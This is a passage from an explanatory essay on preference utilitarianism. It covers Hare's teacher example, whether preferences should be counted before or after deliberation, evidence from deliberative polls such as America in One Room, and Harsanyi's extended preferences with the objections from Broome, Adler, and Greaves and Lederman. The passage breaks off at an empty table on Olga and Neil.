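In each row, the three preferences now concern the same ride, so they conflict. The teacher balances them as he would any competing wishes of his own, and since 4 - 3 - 2 = -1 in every case, he ought to drive. He doesn't need a measure of distance. In Elstein's own statement, the teacher only has to bring the preferences about being John and being Mary back to the actual morning, which is the opposite direction from Hare's.

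The teacher prescribes both that he cycle and that he not cycle. Rabinowicz explains that these prescriptions are pro tanto ("to that extent"), so they don't contradict each other. The teacher ought to take the ride insofar as he wants it in his own role, and ought not to insofar as he opposes it for the case in which he is John. Neither prescription settles what he ought to do all things considered.

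Hare did allow for prima facie moral judgements, which can give way to others. They rest on general principles that have exceptions, and on reflection such a judgement may turn out not to hold in a particular case. A pro tanto judgement still holds when stronger considerations outweigh it. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend to take a child to hospital does the right thing, but the promise still counts for something. As far as Rabinowicz knows, Hare never considered pro tanto judgements, so Elstein's solution adds to Hare's theory.

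The harder question is why the teacher should extend the three preferences at all. Universalizability applies to moral judgements, and his wish to cycle is not one. He can want to cycle this morning without having a view about any other case. He hopes to reach a universal judgement in the end, but that doesn't explain why he should begin by turning each separate preference into a universal prescription. Rabinowicz says he doesn't really know how to deal with this.

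Elstein answers that anyone who uses a preference as an input to a moral judgement treats it as a moral reason. If the teacher thinks his wish is a moral reason to cycle, he has to accept that cycling would be right if nothing counted against it. That is a moral judgement, so it must also hold in the cases where he is John or Mary.

This shows that the teacher has to extend any preference he treats as a moral reason, but he may not regard all three that way. He might think that a taste for sunshine has no moral weight when other people are waiting. The argument also doesn't establish that a reason's weight must match the strength of the preference. Suppose his wish to cycle has a strength of 6, so the plain sum is 6 - 3 - 2 = +1. A principle that doubles the weight of the preferences of anyone who has to wait would give 6 - 6 - 4 = -4. Universalizability doesn't exclude that principle, because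 it mentions nobody by name.

Elstein thinks Conditional Reflection fails for preferences that a person would have only through error or irrationality, and for external preferences that don't bear on the person's own interests. But the teacher doesn't need Conditional Reflection to have his own external preferences. Suppose he also wants everyone to cycle as a matter of principle, with a strength of 2. His total becomes 4 + 2 - 3 - 2 = +1, in favour of the ride. John would leave out this preference and arrive at -1.

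To restore agreement, Elstein applies universalizability a second time, to judgements about which preferences ought to count. The teacher knows that in John's position he would be right to ignore the preference for universal cycling. He therefore can't universally prescribe that people count it, so he must ignore it too. The result is a version of utilitarianism that counts people's informed preferences about their own lives, and the teacher needs some view of people's interests to apply it.

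### What each route takes for granted

T. M. Scanlon asked whether moral decisions should depend only on preferences, a question that challenges both solutions. If the teacher had promised to arrive by ten, he might think the promise itself counted for something, even if nobody minded his being late. Neither minimal revision nor simultaneous extension allows for that thought. Elstein replies that Hare constructs moral reasons out of preferences, so he can't begin with reasons of another kind, and that Scanlon's criticism presupposes a different theory of reasons. The reply is fair to Hare, but someone who thinks promises matter in themselves would first need an argument for Hare's theory of reasons, and neither solution provides one.

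Minimal revision also requires the teacher to accept that every case has equal weight and that he should square the differences. Since the clearest reason for squaring is that preferences should count in proportion to their strength, he has to accept most of preference utilitarianism before he starts revising. Elstein's solution requires him to accept that each preference is a moral reason whose weight equals its strength, and then he only has to add the weights.

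Rabinowicz thinks Elstein's idea may be the best way to fill the gap in Hare's argument, and calls it "somewhat less question-begging" than minimal revision. That seems right, because Elstein's idea doesn't depend on choosing one formula from an infinite family. It also gives universalizability a definite role, since the teacher can't treat his own wish as a moral reason while denying that the same wish would be a moral reason if John had it. This could lead someone to utilitarianism if she already believed that preferences are the only moral reasons and that their strength determines their weight, but Hare had hoped to convince people who believed neither.

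## Should preferences be counted as they are before or after deliberation?

Suppose again that only John is waiting, so the sum is 4 - 3 = +1 and the teacher cycles. Now suppose the teacher first deliberates in the way Rabinowicz and Strömberg recommend, and replaces his +4 with the mean of the two preferences, +0.5. John has not deliberated, so the sum is now 0.5 - 3 = -2.5, and the teacher has to drive. If John then deliberates in the same way, he also arrives at +0.5, and the sum returns to +1.

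| Who has deliberated | Teacher | John | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | +4 | -3 | +1 | Cycle |
| The teacher only | +0.5 | -3 | -2.5 | Drive |
| John only | +4 | +0.5 | +4.5 | Cycle |
| Both | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | Cycle |

This invented example illustrates a general problem. The teacher's +0.5 is half his own +4 plus half of John's -3. Adding John's -3 again gives John's interest one and a half times its normal weight and the teacher's only half. John gets his way and the teacher loses his ride because the teacher was conscientious and John wasn't.

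If only one person deliberates, that can also reverse a verdict in their favour. When Mary is waiting too, the original preferences sum to -1, so the teacher ought to drive. If only John revises his preference to the mean, -1/3, the sum becomes 4 - 1/3 - 2 = +1⅔, and both students have to wait.

Using everyone's preferences from before deliberation would prevent this, but it would also include preferences based on mistakes. If the teacher learns during deliberation that the cycle path is flooded, his earlier +4 would still count in favor of a ride he no longer wants.

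### Keeping the verdict out of the sum

In 1955, Harsanyi suggested a way round the problem by distinguishing two sets of preferences in each person. Her personal preferences are what she wants from her own standpoint, which may include the good of her family and friends. Her ethical preferences are what she wants in the perhaps rare moments when she gives everyone's interests equal weight. A utilitarian adds up only the personal preferences, and the total determines what each person should prefer ethically. The teacher's +4 therefore stays in the list however long he thinks about John, and any ethical preference he forms isn't added, because it should be based on the total.

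The two sets of preferences are hard to separate in practice. On a morning when nobody was waiting, the teacher would want to cycle with strength 4. But if he cares about John, he will enjoy the ride less while John sits in the corridor, and he may want it only with strength 2. The lost enjoyment seems to belong among his personal preferences because it is his own, but he loses it only because of John. Counting the ride as +2 gives John's interest some of the extra weight that Harsanyi wanted to remove, while counting it as +4 includes pleasure the teacher won't have. Observing his choice wouldn't help, because a choice reflects everything he wants on balance. For example, when Batson's participants gave the better task to someone else, they didn't show how much they would have liked it themselves.

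Even so, Harsanyi's distinction suggests that the reason for a change matters more than its timing. When the teacher learns about the flooded path, his later preference is better to use, because he has learned something that affects his own morning. When he lowers his figure for John's sake, the earlier preference is better, because the sum already includes John's -3.

### Dworkin's swimmers

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to a wider class of preferences. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he called a preference external if it concerns the goods or opportunities that other people get, and said that including such preferences is a form of double counting. One of his examples is a choice between a swimming pool and a theatre. In a version with invented numbers, forty residents want to swim, fifty want to see plays, and twenty would use neither building but favour the pool because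 they admire athletes. If all the preferences are equally strong, the pool wins by sixty to fifty. Without the admirers, the theatre wins by fifty to forty. Dworkin argued that each swimmer benefits both from his own preference and from the preference of somebody who wishes him well.

H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied in 1979 that the town counts each person's preference only once, and that leaving out the admirers would mean not counting their preferences at all. Hart seems right about the arithmetic. The teacher's +0.5 counted John twice because the teacher calculated it from a figure that is also in the list. But the admirers didn't calculate their preference from anyone else's, and they might still want a pool if all forty swimmers grew bored with swimming.

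Dworkin has a better argument, based on equality. If the town counts the wishes of people who admire swimmers, it should also count the wishes of people who despise them. A swimmer's chance of getting a pool would then depend on what his neighbours think of people like him. Dworkin believed that utilitarianism appeals to people because it seems to treat everyone as an equal, and that it loses this appeal if it counts external preferences.

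### Which preferences about other people should the sum leave out?

Philosophers define "external preferences" differently. Rønnow-Rasmussen explains that Hare took the term from Dworkin but applied it to any preference that isn't about one's own experiences. The dying man's wish about his burial is therefore external in Hare's sense, even though it has nothing to do with the goods that other people get.

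Lebon adopts Richard Brandt's definition, while allowing that it may have counterexamples. It says that a preference is self-regarding if it could not be fulfilled unless the person who has it existed. This correctly classes my hope that a friend will get a job as other-regarding. But it classes my wish to be richer than my neighbour as self-regarding, even though a fall in his income would satisfy it as well as a rise in mine.

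Hare set external preferences aside only for the time being, but Mane Hajdin argued in 1990 that Hare's method already excludes them. In Hajdin's example, a man wants other people not to engage in homosexual acts, even if he will never know about them. Hajdin thinks I must imagine what it is like for this man to have his preference frustrated. Since the man will never find out, having it frustrated feels exactly like having it satisfied, so I gain no matching preference by imagining it. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that the man has the preference whether or not he ever feels frustrated, and that Conditional Reflection gives me a matching one simply because he has it. If that is right, then under Hare's method the preferences of enough prejudiced people could in principle outweigh those of the people they disapprove of.

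Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion, covering preferences he called antisocial, such as those that come from sadism, envy or resentment. If John opposes the ride with strength 3 because he hates waiting, and with a further 2 because he has a grudge against the teacher, the sum is 4 - 5 = -1. Leaving out the grudge restores the +1. But somebody has to judge John's motives, and people may disagree about them. An employee may call a colleague's bonus unfair, while her manager attributes the objection to envy. Excluding only antisocial preferences also leaves considerate people, such as the conscientious teacher, at a disadvantage, because their concern for others still counts in the sum.

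Excluding all moral and external preferences would remove that disadvantage, but it would also ignore much of what people care about most. Lebon imagines a world in which everyone's strongest preferences are about what should happen in a situation, regardless of their own role in it. A utilitarian who counted only self-regarding preferences in that world would decide every question by people's weaker preferences. In our own world, many people care more about at least one cause than about their own comfort.

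A defender of excluding moral convictions can answer that they aren't claims on one's own behalf. Lebon mentions a man who wants a war to end, and thinks it would be odd to call his work for peace prudent. If the man wants peace for the sake of the people the war is killing, the sum already includes their preferences. He would hardly say that the case for peace would be weaker if he stopped caring about it. This is a good answer when a conviction rests on somebody's interests. It is less persuasive when the conviction is that people should keep their promises to the dead, or leave an uninhabited island wild. There may be no personal preferences that reflect those concerns, in which case excluding the convictions removes the concerns from the sum altogether.

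Lebon also points out that our intuitions about self-interest conflict. If a man has always wanted his family to flourish, it would be odd to say that he gains nothing when it does. Harsanyi's broader notion of personal preferences fits this intuition better than Dworkin's, but under it the interests of people with many devoted relatives can be counted many times.

### Should voters talk first?

Officials counting an election can't separate personal from ethical preferences, because a ballot doesn't record the voter's reasons. One response is to try to improve the preferences before anyone votes. In *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, List (2017) notes that many political philosophers think democracy requires reasoned and well-informed discussion as well as voting, whereas formal theorists have concentrated on how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.

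Jon Elster's essay "The Market and the Forum" (1986) gives a classic statement of the first approach. On this view, people may enter a public debate with selfish or irrational preferences, but they should leave it with informed preferences that take account of others. Elster adds that there would then be no need to aggregate anything, because "a rational discussion would tend to produce unanimous preferences" (quoted in List, Luskin and colleagues, *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, 2013). List and colleagues consider this hope naive, since no large population will ever be unanimous.

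The teacher's case gives a more modest reason to deliberate before voting. If all three people replace their preferences with the mean, the utilitarian sum stays the same, but the result of a vote may change. With preferences of +6, -3 and -2, the sum favours cycling but a show of hands goes against it. Once all three people have a preference of +1/3, the show of hands is unanimously in favour of cycling. Under these idealised conditions, a vote that ignores the strength of preferences gives the same result as a sum that includes it. But if only some of the voters deliberate, they give up part of their influence to those who don't.

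### Agreeing about what the disagreement is

Discussion can make majority voting more reliable without bringing people to the same conclusion. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black described a pattern of preferences, now called single-peaked, that rules out voting cycles. Preferences fit this pattern if the options can be placed in a single left-to-right order such that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. Coal, gas and wind power, for example, run from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive. Someone who ranks them wind, gas, coal fits this order, as does someone who ranks them gas, coal, wind. Someone who ranks them wind, coal, gas doesn't fit it, because gas is closer to wind than coal is.

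Three people who rank their options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B produce a majority cycle. Each option is somebody's last choice. In a single-peaked profile of three options, nobody ranks the middle one last, so these rankings can't fit any left-to-right order. If the third person changes to C, B, A, nobody ranks B last, and the rankings fit the order A, B, C. B then beats each of the others by two votes to one. B is also the median voter's favourite, so the other two people can regard it as a compromise.

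Single-peaked rankings are enough to prevent a cycle, but they aren't necessary. If the third person instead changes to A, C, B, each option is still somebody's last choice, so the rankings aren't single-peaked, but A beats both B and C.

List and colleagues describe three steps by which discussion might produce such rankings. First, people come to see the choice as a trade-off, perhaps between cost and the environment. Then they agree on where each option lies between the two. Finally, each person picks a favourite and ranks the other options by their distance from it. List calls this meta-agreement. People can still disagree about the best option, but the requirement is demanding. A miner who cares mainly about jobs has to accept that the choice is between cost and the environment, or at least rank the options as though he did.

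### What deliberative polls have found

List and colleagues tested the idea with deliberative polls, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin. Researchers survey a random sample of the public and send the participants balanced briefing materials. The participants then spend a weekend in small moderated groups, question panels of experts and policymakers who disagree with one another, and answer the original survey again. The analysis covered nine such polls and thirteen issues, and 132 to 343 people ranked the options on each issue.

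For each issue, the researchers found the left-to-right order that fitted the rankings of the most participants and measured what percentage of participants that was. The table gives five of the thirteen results.

| Issue | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing tax revenue among towns, New Haven | 52% | 80% |
| Electricity policy, SWEPCO (a Texas utility) | 41% | 56% |
| Expanding the airport, New Haven | 77% | 81% |
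| Future of the British monarchy | 65% | 65% |
| Australian head of state | 83% | 78% |

The percentage rose by 10 points on average. It rose by 13 points on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, and fell by just under a point on the three prominent ones. The prominent issues had only three options each, which makes a high starting percentage more likely, but the pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for this. They had expected this pattern because the public had already argued about the monarchy for years, whereas few people had discussed how New Haven's towns should share their taxes.

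The average rise was 15 points among participants who ended the weekend knowing more, against 5 among everyone else. This suggests that participants did more than copy the positions of politicians they liked. But the researchers didn't control who learned more, and the well-informed participants may have differed from the others in other ways.

An experiment within the New Haven poll gives better evidence that discussion was responsible. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed revenue sharing first. In both groups, most or all of the change in opinion on revenue sharing came during the period when they discussed it.

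Before the weekend began, each of the thirteen issues already had an option that no other could defeat by a majority. Discussion made cycles less likely, but these groups had no cycle for it to break.

The rankings became easier to combine, but participants did not generally converge on the same favourite. Agreement about the best option increased on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average.

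Discussion nonetheless changed the majority's choice on eight issues. In the SWEPCO poll, the number of people whose first choice was new wind or solar power fell from 103 to 65, while support for energy conservation rose from 25 to 115. A utility would have built wind farms if it had used the first survey, but helped its customers save electricity if it had used the second.

People's ultimate goals may have stayed the same despite these changes. Participants answered many more factual questions correctly after the weekend, so they may have learned that conservation was a better way to get what they already wanted. When the SWEPCO participants ranked broader goals, the majority's choice also changed, from using renewable resources to avoiding dependence on any single resource. But using renewables may itself have been a means to a cleaner environment rather than an ultimate goal.

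### More disagreement, or less?

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examined two online deliberative polls run with Meta. The 2022 poll, on safety and governance in the metaverse (a shared virtual world), had 6,342 participants from 32 countries. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529. Both polls randomly assigned people to deliberate or to join a control group that only answered the surveys.

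In 2022, opinions became more spread out on 28 of 71 questions among those who deliberated, but on only 2 in the control group. In 2023, this happened on 4 of 44 questions among those who deliberated and on 1 in the control group. Discussion therefore increased disagreement on some issues and reduced it on others, while answering the survey twice without discussion nearly always brought answers slightly closer together.

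The spread of opinions doesn't show whether individuals reconsidered. Everyone could move halfway towards the average, and the order of their answers would stay the same. Goyal and colleagues therefore compared the order of participants' answers before and after. It changed more among those who deliberated than in the control group on 97 per cent of questions in 2022 and 93 per cent in 2023.

The difference was consistent but not large. The figures for the typical question in 2022 imply that about 38 per cent of pairs of participants swapped places after deliberating, with ties broken at random. In the control group, about 35 per cent of pairs swapped places without any discussion. Some of the apparent preference change therefore comes from people answering the same question differently on another day, and measuring how much requires a control group.

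If group pressure changed people's answers, there would be little reason to prefer the later ones. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues list three common worries about discussion: that it makes attitudes more alike, pushes them towards an extreme, or lets some participants dominate. Goyal and colleagues looked for signs of how persuasion worked in a third poll, in which 617 people from 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions deliberated in 2021. They had a language model rate 6,232 statements from the discussions. Where the statements' average support for a proposal was one point higher on a three-point scale, the group's opinion moved 1.6 points further in its favour on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people who hadn't spoken on the proposal, the figure was 1.2 points, so the pattern doesn't arise only from speakers persuading themselves.

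The link between support and opinion change was stronger where speakers justified their views better, while new ideas made no detectable difference. Deliberative democrats would welcome the result about justification, but the rating depended on whether a statement included examples or anecdotes, so a moving story could score as highly as a sound argument. The data also don't establish causation, because some participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then said so in the discussion.

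### Do the changes last?

The best-documented test of lasting effects is America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters from around the United States to Dallas in September 2019. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same surveys. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) examined 26 proposals that had sharply divided Republicans and Democrats. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' average positions had moved closer on 20 of them. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) also found that hostility between supporters of the two parties had fallen considerably.

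Most of the change in policy views disappeared within ten months. The researchers scored participants' views from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 during the weekend, but was back up to 4.01 by July 2020. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell to 4.34. Compared with the control group, participants seemed to show no long-term change in policy views.

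Effects on voting lasted longer. About a year after the weekend, the participants differed significantly from the control group in how they intended to vote, and later in how they voted. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement.

They also argue that the return to earlier views doesn't undermine a deliberative poll as a way of consulting the public. Its purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, and memories fade once participants return to their usual friends and news. Ingmar Persson made a similar point against Hare, who thought a person should generally give priority to what she will want when the time comes. According to Rønnow-Rasmussen, Persson replied that it would be imprudent to defer to a later preference based on a more confused or less complete understanding. By that standard, what the participants wanted on their last day in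 Dallas deserves more weight than what they wanted the following July, at least if they had merely forgotten the arguments. But by July they had also seen ten months of events that they couldn't have taken into account in Dallas.

A law also stays in force long after a weekend of deliberation. If Congress had adopted the participants' average position on immigration in September 2019, most of their shift toward that position would have reversed by July, leaving them with a more liberal policy than they then wanted.

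## Can one set of preferences over whole lives be used to compare everyone's position?

A town that polls its residents must choose between their preferences before and after deliberation, and either set may go out of date. Harsanyi proposed avoiding this choice by imagining an impartial observer who ranks whole positions, each of which includes the tastes of the person who occupies it. If Mary stops minding the wait, she moves to a different position in the observer's ranking, but the ranking itself doesn't change.

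### An equal chance of being anyone

The observer compares positions such as "cycling in the sun as the teacher, with his love of cycling" and "waiting in the corridor as John, with his impatience". A preference between two such positions is an extended preference. She gives each position a number, called its utility, and supposes that she has an equal chance of being each person. She then favours the outcome with the highest expected utility:

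V(x) = [v(x, 1) + v(x, 2) + … + v(x, n)] / n

Here x is an outcome, n is the number of people, and v(x, i) is the observer's utility for being person i in x, with person i's tastes. The utilities below are invented.

| Position | If the teacher cycles | If he drives |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher, with his love of cycling | 74 | 70 |
| John, with his impatience | 40 | 43 |
| Mary, with her milder dislike of waiting | 51 | 53 |
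| Average | 55 | 55⅓ |

The average is higher if he drives, so the observer wants him to drive. The gaps between the columns are still 4, 3 and 2, so her preference matches the utilitarian sum. Persson borrowed these equal chances to create a conflict among the teacher's own preferences, whereas Harsanyi uses them to explain what judging impartially means.

Unlike the list (+4, -3, -2), the table also shows that Mary is better off in the corridor than John is, and that the teacher, even in his car, is better off than either of them. Anyone who wanted to help the worst-off person would need to know this.

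Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, write that Hare and earlier utilitarians took the adding up for granted, and credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it. His formula still assumes impartiality from the start, because it gives everyone equal weight by giving the observer an equal chance of being each person. It also assumes that her preferences among gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, since otherwise there may be no utilities to average.

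Utilities derived from gambles reflect the observer's attitude to risk as well as the quality of each life. Suppose her utility is the square root of well-being, and she can have two people both at 49, or one at 100 and the other at 4. She chooses the equal outcome because its average utility is 7, compared with 6 for the unequal one, even though its total well-being is lower, at 98 compared with 104. To reach utilitarianism, Harsanyi has to assume that equal gaps in utility are equal gaps in well-being. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, considers this assumption open to reasonable debate. Someone who cares about a friend might judge two improvements in the friend's life equally large, yet prefer one of them for certain to an even chance of both or neither.

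Finally, every observer has to use the same utilities. If another observer rated John's position at 42 instead of 40 when the teacher cycles, the average for cycling would rise to 55⅔, and she would want the teacher to cycle.

### Tastes as part of the position

In a passage that Adler quotes, Harsanyi calls the observer's method "imaginative empathy". The observer imagines having another person's circumstances along with that person's education, values and tastes. This avoids the Cherry Pie Problem because she compares being someone who loathes cherry pie and gets it with being someone who loves chocolate cake and gets that, rather than asking whether she herself would enjoy the pie.

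Unlike Hare's teacher, who has to take on John's preference of -3, the observer doesn't have to take on anybody's tastes. She can think about John's impatience without becoming impatient, because his impatience is part of what she is ranking.

Economists had another reason to like the idea, because many accepted ordinalism, the doctrine that we can learn how well off people are only from their preferences. John's and Mary's preferences show what is better for each of them, but not which of them is worse off. One observer's extended preferences cover everybody's position, so they provide a common scale. But if observers disagree about whether it is worse to be John or Mary, an ordinalist has no obvious reason to trust one observer over another.

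### Why everyone was supposed to agree

Harsanyi argued that observers can't disagree if the descriptions of the positions are complete enough. The economists Jan Tinbergen and Serge-Christophe Kolm made similar arguments.

Suppose Ann would rather have an adventurous life and a taste for adventure, while Ben would rather have a quiet life and a taste for quiet. Something must have caused the difference, perhaps their genes or their upbringing. Anyone with Ann's genes and history would rank the two lives as she does. A single formula could therefore give everyone's preferences if it included all the causes. Psychologists could in principle discover this formula by observation, so even an ordinalist could accept it.

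The next step is to add the causes of people's tastes to the description of each life. Ann and Ben now compare two options. One is an adventurous life with a taste for adventure and the upbringing that produces it, and the other is a quiet life with a taste for quiet and the upbringing that produces it. Kolm thought that once the things people rank include everything that makes their preferences differ, they must all rank those things identically. He called this shared ranking a "fundamental preference". Arrow similarly thought that if we count the ability to enjoy a wine as one of the goods a person has, along with the wine itself, everyone should have the same utility function.

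### Comfort and excitement

Broome (1993) argues in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* that this last step confuses what shapes a preference with what the preference is about. Suppose I care more about comfort, and less about excitement, as I get older. A formula for my preferences will include my age, and if I have more comfort than excitement, the utility it gives may rise as I age. This doesn't mean that I like getting older. My age affects how I weigh comfort against excitement, but the formula doesn't show how I feel about age itself.

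The mistake is harder to spot when the same thing is both a cause and an object of preference. In another of Broome's examples, comfort is addictive, so the more of it someone has, the more she cares about it. If she now has h units, the formula for her preferences between amounts of comfort (c) and excitement (e) is:

U = (h/100) log c + (1 - h/100) log e

When she has 60 units of comfort, she prefers (60, 40), meaning 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, to (40, 60). When she has 40 units of comfort, she prefers (40, 60).

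Dividing U by h/100 gives another formula:

V = log c + (100/h - 1) log e

As long as h stays the same, we divide every option's utility by the same number, so the order of the options can't change. U and V therefore represent the same preferences and the same influence of comfort on them.

Someone might now hope to find out which option is better for her overall by rating each one as she would if she already had the comfort it offers. To do this, we replace h with c, which merges the cause with the object:

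W = (c/100) log c + (1 - c/100) log e

W′ = log c + (100/c - 1) log e

The table applies both formulas to two options, using natural logarithms.

| Option | W | W′ |
|---|---|---|
| (60, 50) | 4.02 | 6.70 |
| (40, 60) | 3.93 | 9.83 |

(60, 50) is ahead under W, but (40, 60) is well ahead under W′. The rankings differ because we no longer divide both options' figures by the same number to get from W to W′. We divide the first option's figure by 0.6 and the second's by 0.4.

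Neither formula is a reliable guide to what she wants. She would choose (60, 50) whether she had 60 units of comfort or 40, but W′ ranks the other option higher. W ranks that pair as she does, but it rates (60, 40) and (40, 60) as equal, although she prefers the first when she has 60 units of comfort and the second when she has 40.

The causal argument confuses the cause of a preference with its object in the same way. One formula could cover everybody, but it would contain a separate ranking of lives for each set of causes and no information about how to combine the rankings. Upbringing also enters the calculation twice, as a cause of Ann's ranking and as part of the lives she ranks. Her actual upbringing affects how she ranks even the lives in which she would have been raised differently.

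### The academic and the financial adviser

Broome offers himself as an example of this kind of disagreement. He would rather be an academic with an academic's character than a financial adviser with an adviser's character, even given the conditions in British universities at the time. His reason is that an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge, which he now values in a way he recognises he would not if he were a financial adviser. He expects an adviser to have the opposite preference, because she values an opulent way of life.

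Adding the causes of these values to the descriptions wouldn't settle the matter. Broome could consider a life as an adviser, together with the upbringing that made the adviser love money, and still not want that life. Kolm seems to have thought that people escape the influence of their own upbringing by considering it as one more feature of a life, which Broome calls "a fantasy".

Huang's ventilator experiments offer weak evidence of the same disagreement. Young and old participants wanted different things even when they all imagined an equal chance of being either patient, but they may have imagined the two lives badly.

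Broome also considers a better argument for agreement, which he finds mixed in with the causal one. If I had all of John's characteristics, nothing of my own personality would remain, so that life would be exactly as good for me as it is for John. The same would be true for any other observer. Observers who prefer what is better for them should therefore all rank John's life in the same place.

Broome accepts everything except the assumption that people's extended preferences match what is better for them. Whether John is better off than Mary can hardly depend on what I prefer. Even the preferences of rational and well-informed people may not be reliable evidence of who is better off, because the academic and the adviser could both be rational and well informed and still care about different things. Broome doubts that there is a fact about which of their lives is better. There might be one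 if happiness were the only thing that made a life good, and he suspects that believers in universal extended preferences assumed some single measure of that kind.

Broome is nonetheless sure that we can compare how well off different people are. In a later paper, *Extended preferences* (1998), he argues that ordinalism does rule out such comparisons, and that this is a reason to reject ordinalism.

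### Becoming Cleopatra

Adler agrees that observers may rank lives differently, and he also objects to asking them to imagine having someone else's attributes. His example is Sue Dean, a woman born in 1980, who has to compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's. Cleopatra's life includes being born in the first century BC. If the time of a person's birth is essential to who she is, nobody born in the first century BC could have been Sue Dean, so she would be comparing two impossible states of affairs.

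Sue might leave out the attributes she couldn't have and compare what remains. But a person's memories and experiences may also be essential to who she is, and leaving those out would remove much of what made Cleopatra's life good or bad. Sue could instead think "I am Cleopatra" as an actor does, without supposing that Sue Dean is Cleopatra. Adler replies that her preference would then be about a fiction. She might prefer a story in which she becomes an addict and dies just as she resolves to recover, because it is more dramatic than one about a contented accountant, but that preference wouldn't show which life is better. She could take the thought seriously if she forgot who she was, but then she would lack information that a well-informed preference requires.

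In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) find extended preferences less mysterious. Sue can prefer being Cleopatra to being Shakespeare while knowing that she is neither, just as a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing that she will stay sick. They represent the options as centred worlds, the device that Elstein used to defend Hare, so Sue never has to consider a world in which two people are one. This answers the charge that extended preferences are impossible, but it doesn't by itself show that they measure well-being, because Sue could have them for reasons unrelated to well-being.

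Adler's other objection concerns those reasons. Suppose five people have different incomes, ranging from $20,000 to $100,000. An observer who cares equally about everyone may not mind whether she is the richest or the poorest, since the same five incomes exist in either case. But the richest person is normally better off than the poorest, so her indifference is a poor guide to well-being. Similarly, an observer who believes in punishment might rather be a wrongdoer who goes to prison than one who goes free, although prison is worse for the wrongdoer.

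Greaves and Lederman deal with such cases by counting only self-interested preferences. This is the natural remedy, but it brings back the difficulty of separating what someone wants for herself from what she wants for other reasons. Adler thinks no one has yet done this without relying on judgements about well-being.

### Caring about Cleopatra

Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy. His observer cares about Cleopatra, and for the moment about nobody else, rather than imagining being her. Sue can then ask whether she would rather Cleopatra died from a snakebite or spent the rest of her life in a Roman prison. She doesn't need to imagine having been born in another century, and since she wants only what is good for Cleopatra, her moral views about punishment shouldn't affect her answer.

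An observer can compare two possible lives of the same person by caring only about that person. To compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's in this way, she would have to care only about Cleopatra and, at the same moment, only about Shakespeare. Adler accepts that nobody can do this, so for comparisons between people he asks the observer to judge who is better off.

Explaining well-being by people's judgements about well-being may seem circular. Adler compares it to explaining redness as whatever makes an object look red to normal observers, which still gives us a way to find out which things are red. Greaves and Lederman object that such judgements are beliefs, so Adler's account gives up the purpose of extended preferences, which was to base comparisons on preferences. The objection is decisive against anyone who shares that purpose, but Adler could reply that comparisons between people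 have to start from some judgement about what makes a life go well.

Sympathy can also be paternalistic. An observer who cares about John may think that John needs to learn patience, and so prefer that he wait. Adler allows this, but he also offers a version of his account in which the observer must accept each person's self-interested preferences about their own life. Harsanyi had a similar requirement, which he called the principle of acceptance.

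### A veto for everyone

Since observers may disagree, Adler suggests combining their rankings with a Pooling Rule. Under this rule, John is at least as well off as Mary if and only if every observer ranks John's position at least as high as Mary's. If one observer ranks John's position higher and another ranks Mary's higher, neither John nor Mary counts as better off, and they don't count as equally well off either.

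In effect, every observer has a veto. Greaves and Lederman (2016) point out in *Aggregating extended preferences* that a single person who regards education as a curse could prevent a more educated life from counting as better than an otherwise identical one with less education. For almost any comparison, even a medium-sized country would contain somebody who would veto it. Adler saw that his rule might leave too many lives incomparable, and called for research into alternatives. He also suggested that if facts about well-being consist in agreement among observers, there may be no fact where they disagree. But a theory that can't determine whether Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave has failed at what it was meant to do.

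Other rules have the same problem. Arrow proved that if a rule turns people's rankings into a complete collective ranking and meets a few reasonable conditions, one person must dictate the result. Greaves and Lederman show that a rule can avoid a dictator by leaving some lives unranked, but then everyone has a veto over a wide range of lives, even under weaker conditions than Arrow's.

Each observer's utilities have their own scale, and nothing shows how one observer's scale relates to another's, so it doesn't help to ask the observers how strongly they prefer one life to another. Extended preferences were meant to solve this problem for ordinary preferences, but extended preferences have the same problem when two observers disagree.

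Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the comparison between two lives to depend only on how the observers rank those two lives. The Borda count violates this condition. Suppose each of five observers gives 2 points to the best of three lives, 1 to the next and 0 to the worst. Three of them rank the lives academic, adviser, nurse, and the other two rank them adviser, nurse, academic. The adviser beats the academic by 7 points to 6. If the two observers who ranked the academic last now move it above the nurse, the academic beats the adviser by 8 points to 7, although no observer has changed how they rank those two lives against each other.

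Adler defends independence and asks what relevant information it could exclude. One answer is that ranking the academic last suggests a stronger preference for the adviser than ranking the academic second does. But the ranking doesn't show how large the gaps are, and the result could change again if the list included a farmer. In *Aggregating moral preferences*, Adler (2016) studies a closely related problem for theories on which moral facts depend on what a group of idealised advisers would prefer.

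### Olga and Neil

Even a good rule for combining rankings would leave a difficulty that Greaves and Lederman consider more serious. They describe Olga, who values intellectual achievement above money, and Neil, who has the opposite preference. If preferences determine well-being, Olga is better off as an academic and Neil as a banker. It also seems that one position should count as better than another if everyone would rather have it.

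These two principles can conflict. The following rankings are invented to fit Greaves and Lederman's argument.

| Place | Olga's ranking | Neil's ranking |
|---|---|---|
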